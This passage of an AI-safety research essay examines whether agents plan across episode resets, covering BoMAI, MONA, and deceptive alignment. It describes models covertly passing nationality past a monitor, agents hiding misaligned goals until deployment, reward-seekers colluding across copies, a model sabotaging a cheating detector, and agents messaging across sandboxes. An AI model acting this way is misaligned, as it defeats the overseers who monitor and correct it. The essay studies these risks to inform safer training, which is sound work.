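In all of these systems, later behaviour depends on earlier episodes, but none of the experiments shows a model accepting a lower reward in one episode to do better in the next. When Song and colleagues' program alternates its instructions, the program determines when the model explores. When the model chooses whether to explore, the instructions don't include the number of attempts left, and a score based on the best attempt so far doesn't penalize a poor attempt. Always giving the exploitation instruction worked about as well.

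A model with fixed weights could still make such sacrifices. No update during use gives earlier attempts credit for later rewards, but the model could have learned to plan across attempts beforehand, from multi-attempt training like LaMer's or from human writing about people who experiment before they commit.

*Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes the Horizon Task, a psychological test that separates planning from ordinary curiosity. A player chooses between two slot machines. The first four choices are fixed, so that the player sees, for example, three results from one machine and one from the other. The player then has either one free choice or six. With six, information from the first free choice can improve the other five, but with only one, it is useless. People choose the less familiar machine more often when they have six choices. As with the side passage in the maze, only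 this difference is evidence of planning.

Several papers, including *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) and *CogBench* (2024), have given language models text versions of this task. In *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (2023), LLaMA did not explore more when it had more choices left until it was trained on records of human choices. A model can apparently learn this behaviour by imitation, as in algorithm distillation, without being rewarded for its own later choices.

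Those results come from old models, and a new test would need capable ones. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters explored too little in similar problems, while a 14-billion-parameter model behaved much like one with 32 billion. The test should also check that the model can use what it finds, because a model that does this poorly may gain little from exploring. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) found that every model they tested was worse than simple linear regression at choosing the best option from past data.

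Applying the Horizon Task to episode boundaries would mean making each free choice a separate episode, with a new conversation into which the program copies the record. The model would face the same record under three conditions: one episode left, six episodes left with the record preserved, and six left with the record deleted after each episode. In the earlier two-arm problem, with six pulls and a preserved record, trying the unknown arm first earns 3.9 on average, compared with 3.0 for always choosing the safe arm. With one pull left, or with the record deleted, trying the unknown arm loses 0.1 on average. A model that plans across the reset should therefore explore more in the second condition than in the other two, whereas one that merely reacts to the mention of six episodes would explore equally in the second and third.

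If the prompt's stated goal is the highest total reward over all episodes, giving up reward in one episode shows that the model can plan across resets when asked. If the stated goal is only the highest reward in the current episode, and the model still explores more when the record will survive the reset, it is giving up the reward it was asked to maximize to benefit a later episode.

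## Safety designs that rely on the boundary, the boxed episodic agent and MONA

An agent that never gives up reward in one episode for the sake of another has no reason to seek influence that lasts beyond the episode. Two safety designs aim to produce such an agent. The boxed episodic agent is a theoretical agent that works in a sealed room, and MONA is a training method that researchers at Google DeepMind tested on language models.

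### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. A button opens the door, but pressing it first ends the episode, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

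The argument for safety is that the agent has nothing to gain from power outside the room. It chooses its actions to maximize the reward of the current episode, and it can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, by which time it has received all of that reward. By contrast, a sufficiently capable ordinary reinforcement learner could gain by seizing control of the source of its reward.

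At step $j$ of episode $i$, the agent tries to maximize the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r_{i,j} + r_{i,j+1} + \dots + r_{i,m-1} \;\big|\; h \,\big].$$

BoMAI calculates this expectation with a world-model, a hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from which actions. The sum stops at the end of the episode's $m$ steps, but the history $h$ contains every action, observation and reward since the first episode, and BoMAI uses all of it to decide which world-model is most probable. It therefore has a credit horizon of one episode and a memory horizon that covers its whole existence. In the maze experiments of Duan and colleagues, both horizons ended with the trial.

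On its own, an agent with this combination doesn't give up reward in one episode to gain information for later ones. If each pull in the two-arm problem is an episode, it chooses the safe arm every time, like the earlier agent that remembered everything but was scored pull by pull. Cohen and colleagues therefore hand some whole episodes to a human mentor, who chooses the actions while the agent learns from the results. A mentor episode is more likely when the agent expects to learn more from it. Only the mentor might give up reward for the sake of later episodes. Cohen and colleagues prove that mentor episodes become rare and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. But if the mentor never tries the unknown arm, the agent may never learn how much reward that arm gives.

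### What the theorem assumes

Cohen and colleagues themselves point out a gap in the short argument. The agent might suspect that its true reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the number the operator typed. It could then gain by tricking the operator into doing something, after leaving, that changes the stored number. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well, so the agent can't tell from experience which is true.

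The boxed agent's prior, the probabilities it gives to world-models before it has seen any data, is designed to favor models that use less memory during an episode. A world-model can use unlimited memory between episodes but only $\ell$ memory cells during one, and its prior probability is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A model in which the current rewards depend on events outside the room has to track those events during the episode, which should take extra cells. If $\beta$ is 0.5, ten extra cells make a model about 1,000 times less probable.

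Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its rewards for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. They prove that the probability of the agent eventually settling on benign models for good approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The true environment is among the world-models that the agent considers. The agent must then be able to simulate the entire world, so nobody could run it in practice.
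- Any sufficiently accurate world-model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

The paper offers indirect evidence for the second assumption from a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning agents. Among agents that scored above the median, memory use rose with environment size. The analogy is loose, and the assumption is stronger than it looks. The true environment counts as a perfectly accurate model of itself, so if it weren't benign, the assumption would require it to need more memory than it does. The assumption therefore implies that the room is sealed, and the theorem can't provide evidence for that.

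The theorem also gives no bound on how long "eventually" takes. For the time before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

A smaller $\beta$ strengthens the safety guarantee but weakens the guarantee that mentor episodes become rare. The second guarantee is an upper bound on the amount of mentoring, and it is inversely proportional to the prior probability of the true world-model. If the true model needs 100 cells, halving $\beta$ raises the bound by a factor of roughly $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The agent might need far less mentoring than the bound allows, but the proof does not show that a very cautious version would become useful in a reasonable time.

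### Training one step at a time

MONA, or Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), works with existing language models. It is designed to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action that looks harmless sets up an undesired gain later, even if the overseer, the person or program that supplies the reward, can't recognize the hacking.

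In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action $a_i$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right],$$

while MONA favours the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The developer cuts each recorded run into single steps and trains on each step as if it were a whole episode. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode shrinks to one step while the task continues as before.

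An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans if the overseer approves of their early steps. In the maze with the side passage, suppose that each run counts as one step. Looking into the passage lowers the agent's reward by 0.2 in the first run and raises it by 0.4 in the second. An overseer who knows this would add 0.4 of approval for looking, and the agent would look, as it would if training had scored both runs together. If the overseer sees no point in the passage, the agent walks past it, even though the shortcut exists. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation, and they think MONA would struggle to find anything like Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder.

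Farquhar and colleagues also use a diagram of which variables influence which to prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the current state and the reward and approval for that action, but no later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control those too. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by making a single bad action look good to the overseer, and they say their method doesn't help with this. They advise developers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

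### Loan decisions in two steps

In one experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) processes invented loan applications. It first summarizes an application, and a second model, the monitor, penalizes any reference to the applicant's nationality. The first model then accepts or rejects the loan using only its own summary, and earns 1 if the decision matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicts the label 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. An agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a higher average means that the summaries still convey nationality.

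Ordinary training credits the summary with the reward for the later decision, so a summary that conveys nationality can gain up to 0.6. MONA credits it only with the monitor's score. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method five times. The MONA agents scored roughly 0.4, and the ordinary agents scored higher. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both, so it did not detect what the ordinary agents were passing on. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

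In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded open references to nationality. The ordinary agent still conveyed nationality covertly, so pressure from the monitor can't be the main cause. Credit from the later decision is a better explanation, since the behaviour disappears when MONA removes that credit.

Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether the ordinary agent's two steps had adapted to each other. They gave its summaries to an untrained copy of the model and let the copy decide. Early in training, the agent's own decisions had little advantage over the copy's, but the advantage grew later. The agent seems to have learned first to write summaries that would sway any reader, then ones that worked best with its own second step.

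Another experiment, reported only in an appendix, used a longer unit than a single action. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. MONA trained them on one auction at a time, however many rounds of bidding it took, while ordinary training covered the whole series. Both agents could have earned more over the series by letting whoever had the higher limit win at a very low price. The agents with ordinary training tried several ways to coordinate, and their rewards rose when they did, but they ended up bidding as competitively as the MONA agents. Comparing only the final behaviour would therefore have shown no difference between the two methods. Farquhar and colleagues suspect a problem with their training set-up. As with the RL² agents that learned not to explore, the effective horizon turned out shorter than the credit horizon.

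### Longer horizons and approval based on results

A developer can compromise by counting the rewards of the next few steps and relying on approval for anything later. In a grid puzzle of up to 50 steps, where an agent can interfere with the sensor that checks its work, Farquhar and colleagues found that longer horizons made the agent more capable but also more likely to hack. When they made the interference take more work, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. Outside such a puzzle, a developer wouldn't know how many steps the easiest hack takes.

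A horizon of several steps also doesn't fully block the influence of rewards beyond it. If each action gets credit for its own step and the next one, the return for step one depends on how the agent behaves at step two, and the rewards of step three have shaped that behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues think this coupling is probably more benign than ordinary training but find its effects hard to predict. They also give a small decision problem where an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Because a longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward, they could not prove that a shorter one rules out a given class of hacks.

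MONA loses its short horizon and becomes ordinary reinforcement learning if the overseer plays out the rest of the task and returns the sum of the rewards as approval, because $r^A$ then equals the sum in the ordinary objective. The safest of the six options that Farquhar and colleagues list is for the overseer to predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve actions that would help them do it. Between these extremes, the overseer can consult better forecasters or simulate the outcome.

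One approval method tested in the loan task was close to the unsafe end of the range. A frozen model made the loan decision from each summary, and the result served as approval for the summary. The covert use of nationality returned. The agent could no longer gain by coordinating with its own later step, but it could gain by influencing the frozen model.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested learned overseers on the grid puzzle. In the results Farquhar and colleagues released, ordinary training ended with reward hacking 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. MONA with a perfect overseer had a hacking rate of 0.0% and showed the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent also never hacked the reward, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

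This is weak evidence of safety, as Heath acknowledges, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. The learned overseer consisted of two classifiers, one of which estimated the probability of hacking. Training such a classifier requires examples already identified as hacking, but much of MONA's appeal is that the overseer doesn't need to recognize hacking.

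In the original experiments on the grid puzzle, very noisy approval from the overseer led to more hacking than no approval, although an agent without approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

### The two designs and the four channels

| Channel | Boxed agent | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Ends with the episode | Ends with the step, apart from consequences that the overseer predicts |
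| Memory | Kept for good | Whatever text or state the next step receives |
| Carried-over state | The outside world can change between episodes | No reset between steps |
| Selection by a further outer loop | Not considered | Not considered |

Both designs rely on cutting credit, which can be enough only if nothing else restores it and the agent behaves as its objective implies.

The boxed agent also receives something like approval. One task Cohen and colleagues have in mind is proposing a promising research agenda. The operator would reward the agenda before leaving the room, based on what they expect it to achieve outside. The agent would therefore write long-term plans for people to carry out. It would have an incentive to make those plans convincing, but to make them correct only as far as the operator can tell whether they are.

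The agent could also exploit the operator's concern for the outside world by threatening to cause damage there unless it gets a high reward now. Cohen and colleagues consider this possibility but don't think it is extremely dangerous, because the agent can only act outside through the operator, who could ignore the threat and do nothing.

Limiting credit to a single episode helps with plans that are convincing but wrong. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in the next episode, the operators can ask the same agent for the best argument that its earlier proposal will fail. The agent has no incentive to defend the proposal, because the reward for it no longer counts. If training scored both episodes together, the agent might earn more reward by keeping its criticism weak.

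### When the trained policy is itself a learner

BoMAI calculates its actions directly from its objective, so once it has a benign world-model, its effective horizon can't exceed its credit horizon. A practical version would probably be a trained network, whose behaviour depends on what it learned in training. That network could be an inner learner that, like RL², takes its earlier rewards as input.

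If an agent remembers earlier episodes but was trained from scratch with each episode or step scored separately, it will probably use what it remembers without giving up reward to learn more. But separate scoring does not prevent it from learning, over many episodes, what persuades a particular operator or overseer. The models that McKee-Reid and colleagues tested learned to game their tasks from repeated feedback in much the same way.

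The network might also have learned to plan across episodes before the developer applied MONA, for example through multi-attempt training such as LaMer. MONA would then discourage any unapproved sacrifice that occurs during training. Pulling the unknown arm loses 0.1 on average, so training makes it rarer. Farquhar and colleagues saw something similar in the grid puzzle, where MONA trained the hacking out of an agent that initially always hacked.

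However, if two actions earn the same reward and approval now, and one also makes a later gain possible, MONA's objective scores them equally. Training therefore doesn't discourage a network that already tends to choose the action that prepares for the later gain. Farquhar and colleagues expect strategies that the overseer doesn't understand to lose some reward or approval, which would usually discourage them, but that argument doesn't cover an action that loses neither. They also warn that a model with an instilled "character" may pursue reward hacks that its training doesn't encourage. They claim only that MONA removes the training incentive, not that the goals a model learns stop at the trained horizon.

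### When someone selects on long-run results

MONA restricts optimization to one step, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Krueger and colleagues used the same discount factor in their prisoner's dilemma, but population-based training still produced learners that gave up immediate reward to get more at later steps.

Suppose a developer trains five MONA agents on the loan task and keeps the one that makes the best decisions. Every update stays within the one-step limit, but the developer chooses the winner by comparing whole runs. If one agent's summaries convey a little about nationality, its decisions will match the labels more often, and the developer will tend to pick it. A single round of selection can only favour a leak that arose by accident, but if the developer copies the winner, trains the copies further and selects again, the leak can grow. Context swapping wouldn't prevent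 this, because the developer compares whole runs. The developer could instead compare agents on each step's reward and approval, but would then have to ignore the results the agents are meant to deliver.

The overseer can create a slower loop of the same kind. Suppose a developer retrains the approval model every month on how earlier tasks turned out. The model still gives each approval before that task's outcome is known, as MONA seems to require. But next month's approvals will favour the kinds of actions that led to high scores this month. If some of those scores came from undetected hacking, the approval model will learn to reward the first steps towards it. The operator of a boxed agent would create a similar loop by leaving the box, seeing which advice appeared to work, and rewarding similar advice in later episodes.

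Neither theorem rules out these loops. Both concern the agent's incentives under a fixed source of reward, but in these loops a person or program outside the agent changes either that source or the agent itself.

### When the reset leaves something behind

Between episodes, the operator can act on the boxed agent's advice, so one episode can change the conditions of the next. Cohen and colleagues include this path in their diagram, but their agent gets no credit for using it.

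In the prisoner's dilemma, Q-learning sometimes cooperated even with a discount of 0, because its value estimates mixed the effect of its action with the advantage of a good start. BoMAI's long memory should protect it from this error, because an agent that remembers its previous action can compare its options from the same starting point. Erasing a learner's memory at every reset as an extra precaution could therefore make it less reliably short-sighted.

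With MONA, the effects of each step carry over to the next. If the first move of a longer hack scores well on its own, the agent may make it by accident and then be close enough to find the rest. Farquhar and colleagues think harmful long-term strategies are hard to find by chance, so they consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search. That seems reasonable for a short task, but a system that takes many millions of steps has many more chances to find such a strategy.

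Isolation between runs can also fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned shared board, although they were running in what co-investigator Ryan Greenblatt (2026) describes as separate sandboxes. When runs can communicate but are scored separately, a run gets no credit for helping the others but still gets credit for using their help. The boxed agent's theorem assumes a sealed room, so it would no longer apply if a leak let the agent's actions affect its own rewards through the outside world during an episode.

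## Whether learned goals stop at the trained horizon

Suppose a developer closes all four channels: the environment resets completely, no memory survives, no later reward counts toward an earlier action, and nobody selects agents on long-run results. Training then never rewards the agent for affecting a later episode. The agent may still learn goals that extend beyond the episode, because many different goals produce the same behaviour within it. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and the evidence so far is mostly arguments.

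### An agent that keeps its discount

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes a question-answering system that learns only from randomly chosen episodes. In those episodes, nobody reads the system's answer before a program compares it with an independently produced correct one, so the answer can't influence what counts as correct. One problem Dai lists as unsolved is that training might not produce a model whose only goal is to minimize its error in the current episode.

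In the comments, a user called Ofer imagined an algorithm that randomizes all of a model's weights when it fails an episode and leaves them alone when it succeeds. Each decision depends on a single episode, but if the algorithm runs long enough, it should end up with a model that keeps succeeding, perhaps because its actions in one episode make the next one easier. Dai replied, and Ofer agreed, that gradient descent should work differently, since each update moves the weights away from whatever made the current episode worse, even if it helped later ones.

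Evan Hubinger, commenting as evhub, was less reassured. He thought an agent might well look past the episode without any reward for doing so, because far-sighted agents may be simpler or easier for training to find. Dai doubted this, arguing that some of the weights probably control how far ahead the agent looks, so gradient descent would keep adjusting them until the agent was fully myopic. Hubinger answered that ordinary reinforcement learning has a discount for each step within an episode but none between episodes. He thought an agent acting in the real world, where one episode can affect the next, would naturally generalize by applying something like its discount past the artificial boundary.

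Paul Christiano, another commenter, made the narrower claim that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimizing the reward of each episode. He concluded that the outer optimizer usually doesn't optimize across episode boundaries. This fits how REINFORCE behaved in Krueger and colleagues' game, but it doesn't establish what goals a trained model has learned.

The disagreement between Dai and Hubinger turns largely on what training offers the agent. Let $w$ be the weight that the agent itself gives to reward in the next episode. It will give up an amount $c$ now for a gain $g$ later whenever

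$$w\,g > c.$$

An agent that looks into the maze's side passage gives up 0.2 and gains 0.4, so agents with $w$ above one half look. If training scores each episode separately, it penalizes them for looking, which lowers $w$. But $w$ largely stops falling at one half, because an agent with a $w$ of 0.4 walks past the passage just like an agent with a $w$ of 0. In general, if the best trade in training gains $R$ times what it gives up, $w$ can stay anywhere up to $1/R$. An agent left with a $w$ of 0.4 would ignore every side passage in training and later give up 0.2 for a gain of 10.

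So Dai's argument holds where training contains strong enough temptations to influence later episodes. Perfectly isolated episodes contain none, because no action can affect a later episode. Training on isolated episodes therefore doesn't reward an agent for trying to influence later ones. But it also doesn't penalize the agent for caring about later episodes, unless doing so distracts it from the current one.

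Dai also asked why a developer shouldn't set the discount factor to zero for every step, as MONA in effect does. That would weaken Hubinger's argument, because an agent that kept using a discount factor of zero past the boundary would still give no weight to what follows. ORBIT, at the other extreme, adds up the successes of three episodes without any discount, and the simplest continuation of that rule would count every later episode in full.

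### Goals that form before or after a model understands its training

Carlsmith separates goals that training extends past the episode because longer-term goals make the model score better from goals that extend past it for other reasons. The second kind can form before the model has situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is a model in training and roughly how the training works. Carlsmith's basic reason for expecting such goals is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model given five minutes for a mathematics problem may learn to care whether the problem gets solved, without that goal being limited to the five minutes.

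Such a goal can also form later. A model trained to do science might understand its training for some time without exploiting it, and then develop a wish to understand as much of the universe as possible. Or it might start with a mix of habits and impulses and settle on a long-term goal when it reflects on what it "really wants", as some people do after studying moral philosophy. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this comparison, because many people never reflect this way and those who do often choose short-term goals.

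Carlsmith's definition of an episode uses calendar time, but a model may keep track of simulated steps, tokens or clicks instead. An assistant trained to finish each task within 100 clicks could keep that budget in a job where people take weeks to reply, so its plans would stretch over months. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes goals that outlast the episode more likely. But a goal need not include a time limit to stop at the episode boundary. A model that cares only about answering honestly has no goal for the answer's effects, either during the episode or afterwards.

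The main argument against models learning such goals is that pursuing them wastes effort. Carlsmith imagines the mathematics model spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, which training would penalize. A developer can also test for such goals by offering a coin-collecting model fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and train against accepting the trade. In the terms used above, this raises $R$. If the model learns to take one coin now over 1,000 later, its $w$ must be below 0.001, at least in situations like those in training.

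This test is less reliable once the model has situational awareness. A model that wants coins over all time may then refuse the trade because accepting it would lead training to change its goal. It would be giving up what the trade offers for the sake of later coins, but it would behave exactly like a model that doesn't care about later coins.

Carlsmith is more doubtful about the second kind of goal. Suppose a model's curiosity about the current episode sometimes reduces its reward. Gradient descent could correct this by making the model care about the task. In principle, it could also extend the curiosity's time horizon until the model performed well in order to survive training and satisfy its curiosity later. But gradient descent makes tiny changes, each of which has to improve the score, and a slightly longer horizon gives the model no reason to fake anything if it still expects training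 to change it within that time. Carlsmith compares this to trying to turn a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting his synapses. He doesn't rule the path out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable, as they were when people doubted that eyes could evolve.

### Longer episodes and rewards for foresight

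A developer who wants an agent to work on month-long projects may train it on month-long episodes. Carlsmith points out that this training still puts no direct pressure on the agent to care about distant galaxies in five trillion years, and penalizes the agent for giving up any reward for their sake. He still suspects that longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because an agent trained on them will have more practice thinking about distant consequences and better models of them. He also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that an agent trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about five minutes.

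Hubinger's argument about the discount offers a partial justification. Suppose an agent learns a discount that halves the weight of a reward at the end of the episode. If it keeps that discount, a reward one full episode later has a quarter of its full weight, whatever the episode's length. An agent trained on five-minute episodes would then care somewhat about the five minutes after the episode, and one trained on month-long episodes would care somewhat about the month after. The second agent would give a reward a year away only about 1/4,000 of its full weight. Longer episodes therefore extend the agent's concern further past the episode's end, but this argument doesn't show that the agent would care about the distant future unless it learns no discount at all.

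Developers may also use short episodes to train long-term goals on purpose. In Carlsmith's example, a company rewards actions that are likely to raise its long-term profit. He notes that the agent might learn to please the evaluators instead. If it does learn the long-term goal, he sees a further risk, because an evaluator's prediction gives less information than the outcome itself. The evaluator may be able to tell that a plan will probably make money in three years but not whether it will also cause great harm, and so can't distinguish an agent that cares about the harm from one that doesn't.

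This also applies to MONA, because its overseer approves steps that should help finish the task. An agent could score well by valuing approval, by valuing good steps for their own sake, or by wanting the task finished, and only the last goal concerns what happens after the step. Strict process-based feedback, in which evaluators never look at actual outcomes, has the same problem if they choose which steps to approve by imagining their outcomes.

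### What an inner learner pursues

All of this assumes that the trained network has goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out what that would mean by defining a mesa-optimizer, a network that searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well by an objective represented inside it. This internal objective is called the mesa-objective, and the objective that training uses to adjust the weights is called the base objective. The two can differ. For example, a network that has learned to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may be looking for doors or for red things.

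It remains uncertain whether RL² networks are mesa-optimizers, meaning networks that search for ways to achieve an objective they represent internally. Hubinger and colleagues considered RL² and a similar method by Wang and colleagues the closest existing research to producing mesa-optimizers, since both claimed to have trained networks that run a learning procedure of their own. Mikulik and colleagues later found near-optimal behaviour in such networks, but good performance doesn't show that a network is a mesa-optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well without searching for ways to do it. Similarly, a network could behave near-optimally by using a learned rule that converts counts of wins and losses into actions, with no search and no represented objective.

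An RL² network receives its reward as an input, so it doesn't have to learn what counts as success. In real use, that input is often unavailable. Jan Leike's essay *What is inner alignment?* therefore changes the RL² set-up by hiding the rewards from the network. The outer loop still adds them up at the end of each trial and uses the total to adjust the weights, but the network receives only observations. In the essay's bandit example, each pull produces an observation $o$ and a hidden reward $r = f(o)$, where $f$ is a fixed function. To do well on new bandits, the network has to learn an approximation of $f$, and this approximation is usually stored in the weights, where developers can't easily inspect it.

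In the earlier two-arm problem, suppose the unknown arm shows a green light when it pays, and the network never sees the payout. Training would teach the network to pull the unknown arm first and return to that arm if the light is green. If a later machine shows green when the unknown arm pays nothing, the network will still give up the safe 0.5 to check for green, and will keep pulling that arm once the light appears. It explores and exploits as competently as before, but it pursues the green light instead of the payout. The essay calls this inner misalignment.

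The best real example of an agent learning an unintended goal comes from Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), who trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze and then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. Training had left open whether colour or shape mattered, and the agent went by colour, consistently choosing the star. Training can leave the time span of a goal open in the same way. A network trained on two-pull trials has learned that the second pull counts, but its training doesn't determine whether it would sacrifice earlier reward for the sake of a third. The gem experiment shows that an agent can resolve such an ambiguity in an unintended way, but not that it would tend to choose the longer span.

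The essay proposes retraining the network on the new situations with a reward that the developer trusts. This should work for the green light, because the network visibly does badly there. It would correct a horizon that is too long only if the new situations include a chance to trade reward in one episode for reward in another, and the network's behavior then shows its preference.

### When hiding a goal pays

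Hubinger and colleagues illustrate why a learned goal might not stop at the trained horizon. An agent moves through a small grid for five episodes, two in training and then three in deployment. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B. If it goes to B during training, an update permanently changes its goal to A. An agent whose goal covers only the current episode goes to B immediately and triggers this update. An agent whose goal is to reach B in as many episodes as possible goes to A in both training episodes and then to B in all three deployment episodes.

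Training therefore exposes the short-sighted agent with the wrong goal and misses the far-sighted one. How far-sighted must it be? If it multiplies the value of each further episode by $w$, waiting beats going to B at once when

$$w^2 + w^3 + w^4 > 1,$$

that is, when $w$ is above about 0.68. If training lasted 1,000 episodes and deployment went on forever, $w$ would have to be above about 0.995. Long training thus makes hiding unattractive for an agent with a moderate discount, but not for one with no discount at all.

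An agent that can't tell which episode it is in might gamble. If it goes to B with probability $p$ each time, it can expect to reach B this many times:

$$1-(1-p)^2 + 3p(1-p)^2.$$

Hubinger and colleagues put the best $p$ at about 0.61, but the formula gives 5/9, or about 0.56. At that value, the expected number of visits to B is 1.13, compared with 1 for going there straight away. Training would still catch this agent about 80% of the time.

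The example assumes an agent with a goal that extends across weight updates. The agent must also have an unusual amount of knowledge, because it has to understand what training selects for and expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues think such a goal is most plausible where the training set-up encourages it, for instance because actions have permanent consequences or the agent has to plan between episodes. RL² and LaMer do require planning between episodes, but all the episodes of a trial take place before the update that follows it, so they reward goals that span resets and not the goals spanning updates that deception in this example requires.

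The example also assumes that a single mistake is enough for training to replace the goal. Gradient descent changes the agent only slightly after each mistake, which may give the agent time to work out what training rewards. Hubinger and colleagues identify memory that survives between episodes as an important special case, because an agent could use it to build on its earlier reasoning faster than the updates change its goal.

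### Reward in this episode or in all of them

A model might also want reward for its own sake, either in the current episode only or for every copy that shares its weights. According to a tentative forecast posted on LessWrong in 2026, a model of the first type loses nothing if its developer retires it, so it has little reason to hide its motives. But a model of the second type has reason to evade detection and cooperate with other copies.

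One argument for the wider goal is that a model may see all its copies as itself. Training text usually treats an AI system as a single entity with one name, and developers often train the same character into all its copies. When such a model first begins to pursue reward, it might therefore count its copies' reward as its own. A model that researchers had specifically trained to cheat provides weak evidence for this. When asked to write instructions for a cheating detector, it deliberately wrote poor ones, even though nobody would use the detector in that episode.

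The main counterargument applies when episodes interact. Suppose that after each task, a separate episode rewards the model for admitting whether it cheated. A model that wants reward in future episodes has a reason not to confess, so that developers don't fix the loophole, but it loses reward by staying quiet. Or suppose several copies work on the same code, each scored on its own part. A copy that neglects its part to help another loses reward. Interacting episodes can tempt a model to give up reward in the current episode for reward in others, which isolated episodes don't do, so training can penalize the wider goal when the model acts on it.

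That penalty may teach the model to abandon the wider goal or merely to conceal it. According to the forecast, abandonment is somewhat more likely, partly because the two goals differ only in scope, so a small change to the weights might turn one into the other. Training also offers many chances to help other copies, which could expose the wider goal, whereas a model that wanted to make paperclips would know that it couldn't make any in training and would have little reason to reveal its goal. But because the two goals are so similar, a narrow goal could also widen during deployment, for example through notes that copies leave for one another. And developers who keep whichever model passes their tests may select one that conceals its goal.

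For systems deployed in the near future, the forecast gives 55% to models that seek reward only in the current episode, 25% to models that seek it beyond the episode and strategically hide this, and 20% to models that seek it beyond the episode and don't hide it. These are one forecaster's judgements, not the results of an experiment or calculation. The percentages only divide reward-seekers into three types, and don't estimate how likely a model is to seek reward. One stated reason for the 55% is that training will probably include some interaction between episodes, which wouldn't apply if a developer kept all episodes isolated.

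A learned goal may also cover less than a whole episode. Redwood Research describes "return-on-the-action seekers", which optimize for a single action. They would usually behave like models that seek reward over the whole episode, but might be less likely to attempt a takeover.

### What recent experiments measure

Some recent work measures how far ahead language models choose to look. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave models choices between earlier and later options, adapted from experiments with people. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later options when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses sets of 500 questions, each with one short-term and one long-term answer. A model's choice in such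 a test may reflect what it considers good advice for a manager or an investor, and is weak evidence of whether the model would give up its own reward for an outcome after the episode ends.

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that some agents trained to reach nearby goals become better at reaching distant ones. Skill can therefore extend past the trained horizon, so an agent whose goal also extended past it might be able to pursue that goal.

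*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained at different horizons on command-line tasks. On a text-editing task, the agent trained at the 8K setting succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and averaged 13.0 rounds of interaction, while the one trained at the longer 16K setting succeeded in 3 of 8 and averaged 23.1. On another task, the 16K agent often wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem, and then broke the script or got stuck correcting it. This gives some support to Carlsmith's suspicion that longer training instils habits that persist where they no longer help. However, the habit here is continuing to work within a run, and with eight attempts per agent, the difference in success could be chance.

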